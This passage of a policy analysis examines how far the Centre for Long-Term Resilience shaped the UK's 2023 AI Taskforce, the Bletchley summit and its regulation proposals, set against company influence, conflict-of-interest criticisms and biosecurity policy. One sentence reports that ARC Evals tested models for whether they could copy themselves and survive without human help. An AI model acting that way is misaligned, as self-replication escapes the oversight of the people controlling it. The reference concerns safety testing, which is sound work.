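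Brexit gave Sunak another motive. The European Union was negotiating its own AI law without Britain, and ministers wanted to show that the country could still lead in some field. In June, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), Sunak said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety as well as its intellectual home. After the summit, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) judged it something of a coup, given that few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain take the lead in governing AI.

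Dunn is less impressed and thinks Sunak had little choice. Britain had no frontier model, so it could bring others together to discuss the technology but had no real say in how companies developed it. Dunn's view is probably too harsh, since the companies did let Hogarth's team test their models. But he does identify why a summit appealed, since a country could host one without owning a leading AI company or passing a law.

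There is less sign that Sunak expected to win votes. The Institute for Government suggested that ambition might explain the rush to hold a summit before Britain had settled its own regulations, but also thought people should take Sunak at his word when he said AI mattered, because the summit was unlikely to be popular with voters. Sunak also invited China, although Clifford recalls that the discussions about China were not universally popular in Sunak's own party. Sunak says leaving China out would have been the path of least resistance, and a prime minister looking only for good publicity would probably have taken it.

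The technology industry was not united behind Sunak either. A former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the government was "putting people off AI" with its emphasis on safety. Meta had spent heavily on AI but was not at the 24 May meeting. The companies that most influenced Sunak were the three whose leaders already talked about extreme risk.

### Who remembers CLTR?

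Sunak does not mention CLTR in his conversation with Brad Smith or in his comments to The Star. It is also absent from TIME's reconstruction of the May meeting and from Dunn's long account of AI in Westminster, although Dunn covers de Zoete, Phillips, Clifford and Hinton. In The Star, Hogarth discusses selling his shares and the duty of government, but does not say who recruited him or whose research persuaded him. Clifford knew CLTR's work well, but when he explains what drove events in 2023, he points to Sunak and DeepMind.

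Smith did not ask Sunak about think tanks, and former prime ministers tend to tell stories about the cabinet room and famous visitors. An official who learned from *Future Proof* in 2021 and drafted a useful note two years later would not appear in any of these accounts. Clifford also might not remember which of his ideas about AI came from an interview he recorded in 2021.

But participants have sometimes credited people unknown to the public, as Hogarth did with Rajkumar. If someone from CLTR had played a comparable part in any of the three decisions, one of them would probably have mentioned it by now. CLTR presented a paper on regulating frontier AI to No 10 that summer, after ministers had announced the taskforce, its work on safety and the summit.

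## What did CLTR do once the government had turned, and was its access proper?

CLTR's dealings with the centre of government are easier to trace after the 2023 turn than before it, because a journalist saw one of its internal updates. Laurie Clarke described the update in a POLITICO article before the summit, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. According to the update, CLTR had presented a paper on regulating frontier AI to No 10 advisers and DSIT directors. CLTR was also informally advising teams in the department, and Whittlestone was going to join DSIT on secondment one day a week.

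On 14 November, two weeks after the summit, CLTR confirmed the secondment in a post about the event, writing that Whittlestone would advise on the government's "ongoing approach to regulation". It also said that it had contributed to and reviewed parts of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a 50-page government report that described nine practices AI companies could adopt. CLTR had worked mainly on how companies should report on their models, share information and manage risk internally. Whittlestone attended the first day of the summit.

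By the autumn, Cassidy Nelson, formerly on CLTR's board, was leading its biosecurity team. In October CLTR launched a report by Nelson and her colleague Sophie Rose on the risks at the intersection of AI and biology, and both took part in a workshop that DSIT ran with the Royal Society.

This was a lot of access for an organisation with about nine staff. Most of the AI work concerned rules for companies, the area where ministers were least willing to act.

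### A plan to regulate frontier AI

The paper that CLTR took to No 10 was almost certainly the one that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published that July as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Its six lead authors included Whittlestone and Jade Leung, who had contributed to *Future Proof* and now worked at OpenAI. *Future Proof* had proposed no rules for AI developers, so the new paper was a large step for both of them.

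Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators could not wait until somebody used a model in a hospital or a power station. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and cannot easily stop people misusing it once it is on the market. Models also spread. After Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

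The group wanted developers, academics, ethics experts and consumer representatives to jointly write safety standards that governments could later turn into law. At a minimum, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably it did what people intended, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine how the developer could release the model. The developer would repeat the assessment if new information emerged after release.

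Suppose a model could help scientists design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine's protection. The developer might release it with strict safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If a model could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and order its manufacture without help, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Testers would compare the risk with what people could already do without the model, so a chatbot would not count as dangerous just for repeating easily available instructions.

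Governments would also need to know what companies were building. Anderljung and colleagues suggested registration and reporting requirements, audits, and legal protection for employees who disclosed safety problems. To enforce the standards, a government could give a supervisory authority the power to name and fine companies that broke them. The government could go further and require a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as drug companies need approval to sell a medicine. It might even require a licence to develop a frontier model, and a company might then have to show, before it began training, that it could protect the model from theft.

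They thought licensing would probably be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and would make sense only if later models posed a large enough threat to public safety. They also admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law, and that much of their discussion fitted the United States best.

### The guide for British policymakers

CLTR's next paper was a guide for Whitehall, produced in August with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) examined what could go wrong when an AI system is designed and trained, when it is first used, and as it affects society over the long term, and what the government could do at each stage. Whittlestone was again a co-author.

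The guide was more practical than the July paper about how the government would get information. Developers would tell the government what a model was for, how much computing power and what data they had used to train it, and how it had performed in tests. Officials could keep these details in a central register. The government would also collect reports of accidents and misuse to spot patterns, and support rewards for outsiders who found faults in AI systems.

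Janjeva and colleagues treated licensing as a distant possibility that could take many years to set up. They suggested that the government could start by registering anyone training the most sophisticated language models, as it already did with companies that handled nuclear materials. They also wanted ministers to draw "red lines" around critical infrastructure, so that AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of tasks without further instructions, would not control the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. *Future Proof* had made a similar recommendation about nuclear command two years earlier.

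They said bluntly that Britain was "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI, and that the white paper's emphasis on avoiding burdens for investors did not fit well with Sunak's speeches about safety.

The proposal on model reporting is the easiest to trace into a government document. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested an information-sharing scheme in a June blog post, and the August guide repeated it. CLTR then worked on the same subject for *Emerging processes*. Other people had been asking companies to document their models for years, so the idea did not originate with CLTR, but CLTR probably had some effect on how the government described it. The government left the practice voluntary.

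CLTR was still asking for more the following spring. It reported that it had written a policy brief for DSIT on how frontier AI developers should govern risk, partly to inform future regulation, and that it was still advising the department's policy teams. It also joined a roundtable with Donelan before the next AI summit, in Seoul. After almost a year of close contact, CLTR's visible results were mostly guidance, and none of the legislation it wanted had passed.

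### Jade Leung's route into government

Leung is the clearest case of a *Future Proof* contributor who later took a government post on AI. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked as governance lead at OpenAI. AISI reported that she joined the Taskforce in October 2023, about three months after the regulation paper came out. By May 2024 she was its chief technology officer.

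Jade Leung's influence has grown since then. On 15 August 2025, the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) announced that she would divide her time between No 10 and the institute and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. This taskforce is separate from the 2023 unit with a similar name, which had long since become the institute.

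Someone who had helped to write a think tank's recommendations in 2021 was advising the Prime Minister four years later, and that kind of influence lasts longer than a briefing. This does not mean that CLTR placed her in the role. She had already left its board, and few people knew as much about both AI companies and public policy.

The other obvious case is Whittlestone's secondment, which was part-time and left her in charge of CLTR's AI work. She and Leung were also both connected to GovAI, whose page *Jess Whittlestone* lists her as an affiliate.

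### Was the influence hidden?

Critics accused this network of having influence the public could not see, serving AI companies, and pushing other harms off the government's agenda. These accusations are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

The critics' best evidence of secrecy is the internal update. CLTR had briefed people close to the Prime Minister on a plan to regulate a whole industry, and the public found out from a journalist. Clarke's article also linked Sunak's new concern about AI to effective altruism, the movement that had funded much of the early work on AI safety.

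CLTR had made its views public in the July paper and the August guide. It also mentioned the secondment in its November post, though only in the last paragraph. CLTR did not say in the post who would pay for Whittlestone's day at DSIT or how she and the department would keep her two jobs separate.

In POLITICO, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who himself works on existential risk, criticised the use of secondments. The difficulty in Whittlestone's case was that she had helped write a proposal for regulating AI developers and would now advise the officials deciding how to respond to such proposals. An official reading a draft might not know whether a sentence reflected the department's analysis or a think tank's campaign.

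On the other hand, secondments are normal in Whitehall, DSIT badly needed people like Whittlestone, and CLTR had no product to sell it. The arrangement was probably worthwhile. But a department that brings in a campaigner to work on the policy she campaigns about should publish the terms. A few lines on a government website would have answered most of Kemp's concern.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* is often read alongside the POLITICO story, but it does not name CLTR. It reports an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, into four people connected with the Taskforce. Two of them had ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI. In 2017, when the funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, he was working for OpenAI, serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive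 director. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism.

Christiano's connections were close enough that the government should have explained how it had dealt with them. Krueger's grants are less troubling. Byline Times said he had "personally received" the money, but grants of that size to an academic normally pay for research, and they do not show that he gave the government bad advice. The article also said that effective altruism centres on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the income. That is only one of the movement's ideas, and it had little to do with why the government wanted these researchers.

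The Citizens asked a better question about recruitment, which was why the government had not chosen experts with "a different outlook". There is no good public answer. In its first progress report, the Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Byline Times asked the department what that meant in practice and got no reply.

Open Philanthropy later answered a similar accusation in the United States. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This reasonably defends the funder's opinions, but it does not address whether the people it funds should disclose more about their work inside governments.

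### Did CLTR serve AI companies?

Some critics suspected that talk of catastrophe suited the largest AI companies. According to Byline Times, these companies had much to gain by distracting people from what they were already doing and by "pulling up the drawbridge" against competitors. Companies that can afford lawyers and a safety team can get a licence more easily.

The July paper gives this suspicion some support. Three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research lab. Leung was advising OpenAI by June 2021 and stayed on CLTR's board until the end of 2022. For about 18 months, one of CLTR's directors had a role at a company whose products CLTR wanted the government to watch more closely.

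The text itself reads less like a favour to the industry. The authors said self-regulation would not be enough and wanted outsiders to check companies' work. They warned that regulators without enough expertise could end up serving the companies they supervised. They also accepted that regulation can make established companies more powerful, and said governments should "actively" fight this when designing the rules. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and a waiting period before former regulators could join a company they had overseen. But these protections were optional, and a government could easily have adopted the licence without the subsidies.

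Whittlestone was aware of the problem. She told TIME that AI companies "keep saying the big societal benefits are just around the corner" and that she was "somewhat skeptical". She hoped the summit would lead to real oversight instead of "pinky promises from companies". According to TIME, she wanted to take extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest of an industry job. This describes her own position fairly, but it is less accurate for the group she wrote with.

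Janjeva and colleagues were even more suspicious of the industry in the August guide. They warned that if the government hesitated, the loudest voices, often from industry, would shape policy around their own interests. They said officials who met the companies' new trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, should also meet unions. They also wrote that companies with the largest share of the AI market might have to give up some of their profits if AI replaced many workers, which OpenAI is unlikely to have asked a think tank to say.

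The companies' later conduct also fits the theory poorly. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Altman called regulation "essential" in Congress and 15 months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, treats this as evidence that the companies were never very committed to regulation, which seems right. But if licences had been a good way to keep out competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep asking for them.

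The question was never tested in Britain, because the government did not introduce licences. The companies did better out of the voluntary arrangement, which let them help test their own models and answer questions about safety without any new legal duties. After the summit, CLTR said publicly that the voluntary arrangement was not enough. It wanted governments to set clear requirements and be able to check that they were met, so that companies could not "mark their own homework".

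CLTR's association with the companies probably affected which ideas it took seriously, as it would for anyone who regularly wrote papers with their staff. But its main recommendations from July to November 2023 would have cost the companies money and limited their freedom, and no published evidence suggests that CLTR softened them at the companies' request.

### Did extreme risks crowd out other harms?

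The strongest criticism, which had less to do with anyone's motives, was that the government was hearing from too narrow a group and neglecting the harm AI was already doing. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made this objection in POLITICO. Just before the summit, Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, also noted complaints about its narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus", although he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying.

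CLTR partly agreed. Whittlestone, who had mostly worked on extreme risks, told TIME that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers were paying too little attention to inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. She had encouraged officials to bring AI ethics experts into the summit. She also argued that the two sets of problems often had the same solutions, such as more scrutiny of technology companies.

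In the August guide, Janjeva and colleagues had likewise asked ministers to listen to people whom AI had already harmed, including gig workers managed by algorithms, artists whose work had been used by companies to train AI, and pupils given unfair exam grades by an algorithm. After the summit, CLTR again urged the government to draw on a wider range of civil society groups. It reported that some people at the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, thought technology companies had pushed for the narrow focus to control the debate about regulation. CLTR itself had found more agreement than disagreement there.

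CLTR could say this more easily than it could change it. It existed to make governments care about extreme risks, and by the autumn of 2023 the British government did, whether because of CLTR or others. CLTR asked officials to invite more people, but it already had a desk in the department one day a week, and most of those people did not.

The government answered that it was dealing with both. In September 2023 ministers told Parliament that their central team would "monitor risks holistically", according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that reproduces debates. When the government introduced the AI Safety Institute in November, it listed disinformation and biased advice among the risks. By early 2024, Hogarth had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on AI's effects on society. The summit may also have been broader than its critics feared. GZERO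 Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* noted worries that the government leaned too far towards effective altruism, but found that the programme left plenty of room for discussion.

Later events gave the critics more support. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, a minister told MPs that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The department was handling those questions separately, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on checking AI systems. Parallel Parliament (2025) records the minister saying that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". If so, the government had made the institute sound broader in 2023 than it was.

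It is harder to show that work on present harms would have received more support without the turn to safety. The AI Now Institute argues that concern about existential risk drew attention away from new policy and from enforcing existing law. But British ministers decided against new AI legislation in March 2023, when they still treated existential risk as a remote possibility. The £100 million had not been meant for research on discrimination either, and the money that moved to safety came mostly from plans to use more AI.

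But the government's attention was limited. Sunak could hold only one summit that autumn, and he chose to focus it on the dangers that CLTR and the AI companies talked about most. People who had lost a job or a university place because of a faulty algorithm had good reason to wonder why they had no equivalent meeting.

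## Does the early groundwork explain the speed?

The early groundwork mostly doesn't explain the speed. In the two years after *Future Proof*, the government adopted few of its larger recommendations. Then, in less than three months, it announced a taskforce, shifted its focus to safety and called a world summit. ChatGPT, the AI companies and Sunak explain that pace better than anything CLTR did. The early work may well have affected what the government built and whom it hired, but most of the credit for that belongs to the wider field of AI safety research, of which CLTR was a small part.

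### Policy windows

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why years of apparently wasted advice can suddenly become useful. John Kingdon, who studied American federal politics in the 1980s, distinguished between the problems politicians are paying attention to, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political motive to act. These usually develop independently, but occasionally they come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window.

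Once a policy window opens, ministers have little time to develop a proposal from scratch. Cairney (2018) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that advocates need a workable proposal ready before anyone asks for it. They also have to get officials used to the idea, which can take years. Kingdon compared advocates in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, who need skill but cannot make the wave. Cairney adds that advocates can have more control in smaller systems, such as a regional government. Britain's AI policymaking in early 2023 was arguably a small system, with hardly any specialists and a department that was only weeks old.

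CLTR had a costed plan and had spent two years talking to officials when ChatGPT came out. This fits Kingdon's account, but the fit is weak evidence, because after almost any crisis someone can find an earlier report that recommended something similar. If ministers had ignored AI in 2023, a follower of Kingdon could have said that the policy window had never opened. It would be more useful to know whether ministers used CLTR's proposals or somebody else's.

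The question is hard to answer because CLTR did much of its work in private. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes "visible" policy entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists, from "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academics. CLTR was both, so a lack of public credit is weaker evidence against its influence than it would be for a campaign group.

### How to test the claim

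Researchers who study a single event often use process tracing, which means looking for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts such evidence by how much it can prove. A true explanation must pass a "hoop" test, while "smoking gun" evidence would be hard to explain any other way.

Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. One suspect had been lurking around the stables for inside information about a race. The killer had to be near the stables, so the suspect passes that hoop test, but so does everyone else who was there, including the horse that killed the trainer. Passing a hoop test shows that an explanation is possible without proving it. Failing to find a smoking gun weakens an explanation only somewhat, since people often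 leave no such evidence.

A note to Sunak from spring 2023 that drew on *Future Proof* would be a smoking gun, but nobody has published one. Most of the evidence for CLTR's influence is weaker, the kind Collier calls a straw in the wind. For example, a phrase in a government strategy that resembles one of CLTR's makes influence slightly more likely.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier warns that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. ChatGPT could have made ministers want to act while earlier work determined what they did. The table therefore separates the timing of the ministers' actions from their content, and lists what each version of the claim predicts.

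| | No taskforce or summit without the groundwork | The groundwork hastened or shaped the response | The groundwork made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials were preparing to act on extreme AI risk before ChatGPT | Britain acted after ChatGPT, but sooner than similar countries | Britain acted after ChatGPT, about when similar countries did |
| Content | The main decisions follow earlier proposals | Some details follow earlier proposals | The ideas came from ministers, companies and existing government models |
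| Staffing | People from CLTR's circle helped to make the spring decisions | People from that circle joined soon afterwards | The recruits came from elsewhere |
| Testimony | Decision-makers credit the groundwork | Some of the officials who worked on the details credit it | Nobody involved credits it |

### Timing

The boldest version of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the March white paper, which came out four months after ChatGPT and treated the worst outcomes of AGI as improbable. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers gives an idea of how much this evidence should count.

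Suppose someone starts with even odds between two explanations, that the groundwork set the timing of the 2023 turn and that outside events did. If the groundwork had been about to change the government's mind, such a dismissive white paper would have been surprising, perhaps 20% likely. If the government was going to move only when events pushed it, the same white paper would have been fairly ordinary, perhaps 60% likely. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those two figures:

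new odds = 1/1 × 0.20/0.60 = 1/3

The odds are now 1 to 3, so the chance that the groundwork set the timing has fallen from 50% to 25%.

The 20% is the figure most open to argument. Officials draft white papers over many months and clear them with other departments, so a team that had changed its mind in February might not have been able to change a text due in March. Raising the 20% to 40% for this reason would give odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance, so the white paper would still count against the groundwork, but less heavily. Repeating the calculation for the April press release, which had the same emphasis on industry, would be a mistake because the same department wrote it a few weeks later and it adds little new information.

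The calculation does not measure CLTR's influence on content. Officials who were unmoved by extreme risks in March could still have used CLTR's proposals in June, once Sunak wanted proposals.

Accounts from the time also connect the change to outside events. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, a week after the statement on extinction, and says that lawmakers were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots. If officials had spent two years preparing for this, they would presumably have been calmer.

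Clifford gave MPs a more technical reason a week after the summit. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected models released in 2024 to have cost between 10 and 100 times as much. More investment reliably produced more capable systems, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do. Sunak had therefore wanted governments to meet during what Clifford called "the calm before the storm".

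Whittlestone and Clark had made much the same argument in 2021, suggesting that governments track computing power to anticipate developments in AI. So people around CLTR had the right idea early. By the summer of 2023, though, Clifford could have heard it from almost anyone who worked in AI, and the companies' release schedule had made it urgent.

### Content

Ministers used a ready-made model in spring 2023, as Kingdon would have expected, but it was the Vaccine Taskforce rather than the network of departmental specialists in *Future Proof*. The precedent probably saved time, because ministers could name a recent success instead of arguing for a new kind of organisation, but it cannot explain why the AI unit ended up working on safety.

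The idea of a summit was also older than CLTR. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that a House of Lords committee raised it in 2018. It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued to Sunak in May 2023 that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. This seems to conflict with Sunak's memory of thinking of the summit himself overnight, although people sometimes remember a visitor's suggestion as their own. Neither the Lords nor the chief executives needed CLTR to suggest a summit, and *Future Proof* had not proposed one on AI.

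Nobody in government had acted on the Lords' suggestion for five years. A prepared idea is evidently not enough. Someone also has to raise it when a prime minister is listening, and in this case the heads of AI companies did.

Safety testing had yet another origin. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors. He saw problems with leaving this to companies, because they knew too little about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and competition would push them to spend less time on testing in future. At the summit, Sunak announced that nine developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release.

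The government was therefore extending work that companies and a few non-profits already did. One of those non-profits, ARC Evals, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help, according to the UK government. The case that early groundwork explains the Taskforce's speed is strongest here, as long as that groundwork includes more than CLTR's. If no one had already worked out how to test models for dangerous abilities, the Taskforce would have spent its first months designing tests and might have had little to show at Bletchley Park.

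### Staffing

The Taskforce's first recruits came mostly from technical AI research. By September 2023 the UK government had hired people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. The first advisory board had seven members, including Bengio, Christiano, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, two other national security officials and a family doctor.

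The seventh was Clifford, the vice-chair, who had read *Future Proof* and praised it in 2021. He meets the most important requirement of the strongest version of the claim, that someone familiar with the early proposals was close to the decisions. But Clifford had many other ways to learn about AI risk, including from the companies' leaders, so his familiarity with *Future Proof* shows only that CLTR could have influenced the Taskforce.

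CLTR was not among the Taskforce's first partners, but this is weak evidence against its influence because the Taskforce was looking for people who could test models and CLTR wrote policy. The timing of arrivals from CLTR's circle is better evidence. Leung joined in October, and Whittlestone's secondment also came after the spring decisions. Both arrived too late to have caused those decisions, though they could have affected how the government carried them out, as the modest version predicts.

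Other groups also supplied people. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that the Oxford centre wrote memos for British policymakers that year and seconded staff to DSIT. Rajkumar, the department's first frontier AI researcher, was one of David Krueger's doctoral students at Cambridge, according to POLITICO. Krueger then came to help plan the Taskforce's research. Universities and technical non-profits had been training people like these for years, so Hogarth could probably have hired nearly the same team if CLTR had never existed.

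### What the advocates thought

Sunak and the other decision-makers who have spoken about 2023 do not mention CLTR. More surprisingly, some of the people who had been trying to persuade the government did not think their efforts had persuaded it.

Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who wrote about research funding for *Future Proof*, told POLITICO before the summit that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years about pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. He thought ministers were now more willing to listen because "the world's gotten worse", and he wasn't sure the groups had become any better at advocacy.

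Belfield had a good reason to claim credit, which makes his view that events were responsible more persuasive. But he identified with effective altruism, and the article was about whether the movement had too much influence over Sunak, so he might well have preferred to credit events. Still, his explanation matches the dates, and it is compatible with the modest version of the claim, that advocates could have been useful in 2023 simply because they were still there, even if they had not become any more persuasive.

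Clifford's remarks that June suggest the advocates had not reached very far into government. POLITICO reported that he told an effective altruism conference in London that most people in policy did not know arguments about AI risk that most of his audience would know. He urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. He was recruiting, so he may have exaggerated the gap. But he knew Whitehall well, and if two years of work by CLTR and its allies had made these ideas familiar to officials, he would have had less reason to say this.

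### Why other governments moved at different speeds

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings about extinction reached every rich country at the same time. These events explain why governments acted in 2023, but not why Britain created a testing unit and held a summit before anyone else. The reason must be something particular to Britain, and the early groundwork is one possibility.

The United States moved almost as fast. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. His administration announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit. The US government also had plenty of advice on extreme AI risks from RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship scheme that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.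 But the American institute started with much less money. TIME puts the British institute's budget at about ten times the size.

Canada was slower, even though it had a head start. It had published a national AI strategy in 2017 and introduced an AI bill in June 2022, months before ChatGPT. In September 2023 it produced a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, but it did not open a safety institute until November 2024. Canada had scientists who were worried about AI, including Bengio, who worked in Montreal but joined the British Taskforce's advisory board. But it seems to have lacked a well-established group that turned such worries into proposals for officials.

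France took a different approach. In September 2023 its government set up a committee on generative AI whose members included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about existential risk, and Arthur Mensch, who ran the new French AI company Mistral. That autumn France resisted binding rules for foundation models in the European Union's AI law. In January 2025 it created an institute to evaluate AI, and the following month it hosted a summit in Paris. Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that the summit felt like "a slight change away" from the agenda he had set at Bletchley Park.

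The two countries with the most developed networks of advisers on extreme AI risk acted first, which is probably the best evidence that groundwork of some kind mattered. France had excellent AI researchers and heard the same public warnings, but the people its government consulted were more worried about falling behind, and its policy followed their advice.

But Britain and the United States were also home to the leading AI companies, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of advisers from that of companies. The governments also did not act independently of each other. Once Sunak had set a date for the summit, the Americans had a good reason to have something to announce by then, and TIME counts the United States, Singapore and Japan among the countries that copied the British unit. Japan and Singapore did so without an equivalent of CLTR. Some governments showed less urgency. Civil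 Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reports that Germany officially responded to the new institute by saying it was "interestedly taking notice".

DeepMind's presence in London helps explain Britain's speed, since ministers could easily consult Hassabis and the Taskforce could recruit researchers who already lived nearby. Canada had no company of that standing, and France's Mistral was only founded in 2023. But DeepMind had been in London since 2010, and none of the four earlier prime ministers in that period created a safety unit. Its presence probably made Britain more responsive once the technology improved, without determining when it responded.

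Sunak's freedom to act explains the pace even better. He could create a unit inside a department, ask companies for access and invite foreign leaders to a meeting without passing a law. Biden could act by executive order, but he depended on Congress for money, which may be why the American institute was so much smaller. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, treats the summit as a personal bet by the Prime Minister. Sunak told Tools and Weapons that, having worked in California, he had thought about AI before taking office in autumn 2022, and that he wanted Britain to be well placed. His predecessors had the same powers but were less interested in using them on AI.

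In the same conversation, Sunak said that a prime minister can announce things and make a few important phone calls, but needs a team to do the rest. His team travelled to capitals and companies around the world to negotiate the summit. The team was carrying out a decision Sunak had already made, though, and CLTR is not known to have been involved in it.

Sunak's authority explains how quickly the government moved after he made up his mind, but he could have spent the money on something else, and someone had to convince him that AI was dangerous as well as useful. The companies' leaders clearly did much of this. Years earlier, AI safety researchers had helped persuade some of those leaders to take extreme risks seriously, so the field's early work probably influenced Sunak more through OpenAI and DeepMind than through Whitehall. Very little of that influence was CLTR's.

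### The biosecurity comparison

On 12 June 2023, the day Sunak announced the AI companies' promise of access to their models, the Cabinet Office published a new Biological Security Strategy. CLTR had worked on AI and biosecurity with the same methods, many of the same people and some of the same proposals. The strategy therefore helps show what CLTR could achieve without something like ChatGPT prompting ministers to act.

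The early groundwork achieved quite a lot, but slowly. The government had published its first biological security strategy in 2018, before CLTR existed, and decided to update it after the pandemic. It asked for evidence in February 2022 and received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, according to the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy summary of public response* (2022). CLTR took part in this consultation and then in a series of roundtables with the Cabinet Office team writing the strategy.

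Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, listed the commitments that matched what CLTR and its partners at Cambridge had asked for:

- a lead minister and a senior official with overall responsibility for biosecurity, and a lead department for each of 15 goals
- an outside advisory board to check the government's work, which they connected to the three lines of defence in *Future Proof*
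- a Biosecurity Leadership Council of academics and industry leaders
- a surveillance network that would eventually use genetic sequencing to detect unknown pathogens
- regular exercises to test the government's plans

The strategy's leadership council and search for unknown pathogens match *Future Proof* more closely than anything the government did on AI, although an advisory board is weaker than the independent institute that Ord and colleagues had wanted. The UK Government's launch announcement, *Dowden*, quoted Nelson alongside the Deputy Prime Minister, the chief scientific adviser and the head of the UK Health Security Agency. Nelson was the only person quoted from outside government, and departments do not usually quote people they don't know in such announcements.

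Even here, CLTR shares the credit. Rose and colleagues traced the leadership council to a submission to a 2019 parliamentary inquiry. One of the Cambridge partners almost certainly wrote it, since CLTR was only incorporated that November. CSER and BioRISC, another Cambridge group, had also asked for a coordinating body in their *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*. Rose and colleagues said only that the commitments "reflect" their recommendations, so officials might have made the commitments anyway.

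As with AI, the government did less where CLTR wanted new rules. After the strategy came out, Rose and colleagues were still asking ministers to commit formally to considering rules on DNA screening. They also could not tell whether any of the £1.5 billion a year the government advertised for biosecurity was new money.

COVID-19 complicates the comparison, because it was a much larger shock than ChatGPT. ADS Group's *Protecting against future pandemics through partnership* (2023) notes that even the 2018 strategy was partly a response to an attack, the Salisbury poisoning. The new strategy also followed a crisis, though COVID-19 had begun more than three years earlier. Biosecurity already had laws, budgets and several departments with responsibilities to protect, and officials had to agree on 15 goals across all of them. AI had far fewer people to consult. The Taskforce may have moved quickly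 partly because so little existed before it.

Slower work can last longer. For example, the Biological Security Strategy has survived a change of government. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) still treats it as the framework for the country's biosecurity and sets new commitments for the coming year.

Biosecurity should have been the easiest area for CLTR to set the government's pace. It had a detailed plan and met regularly with the team writing the government's biosecurity strategy, and the public had just lived through a pandemic. Ministers had promised the strategy for autumn 2022, but it came out more than six months late.

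## Was paying for this work early a good bet?

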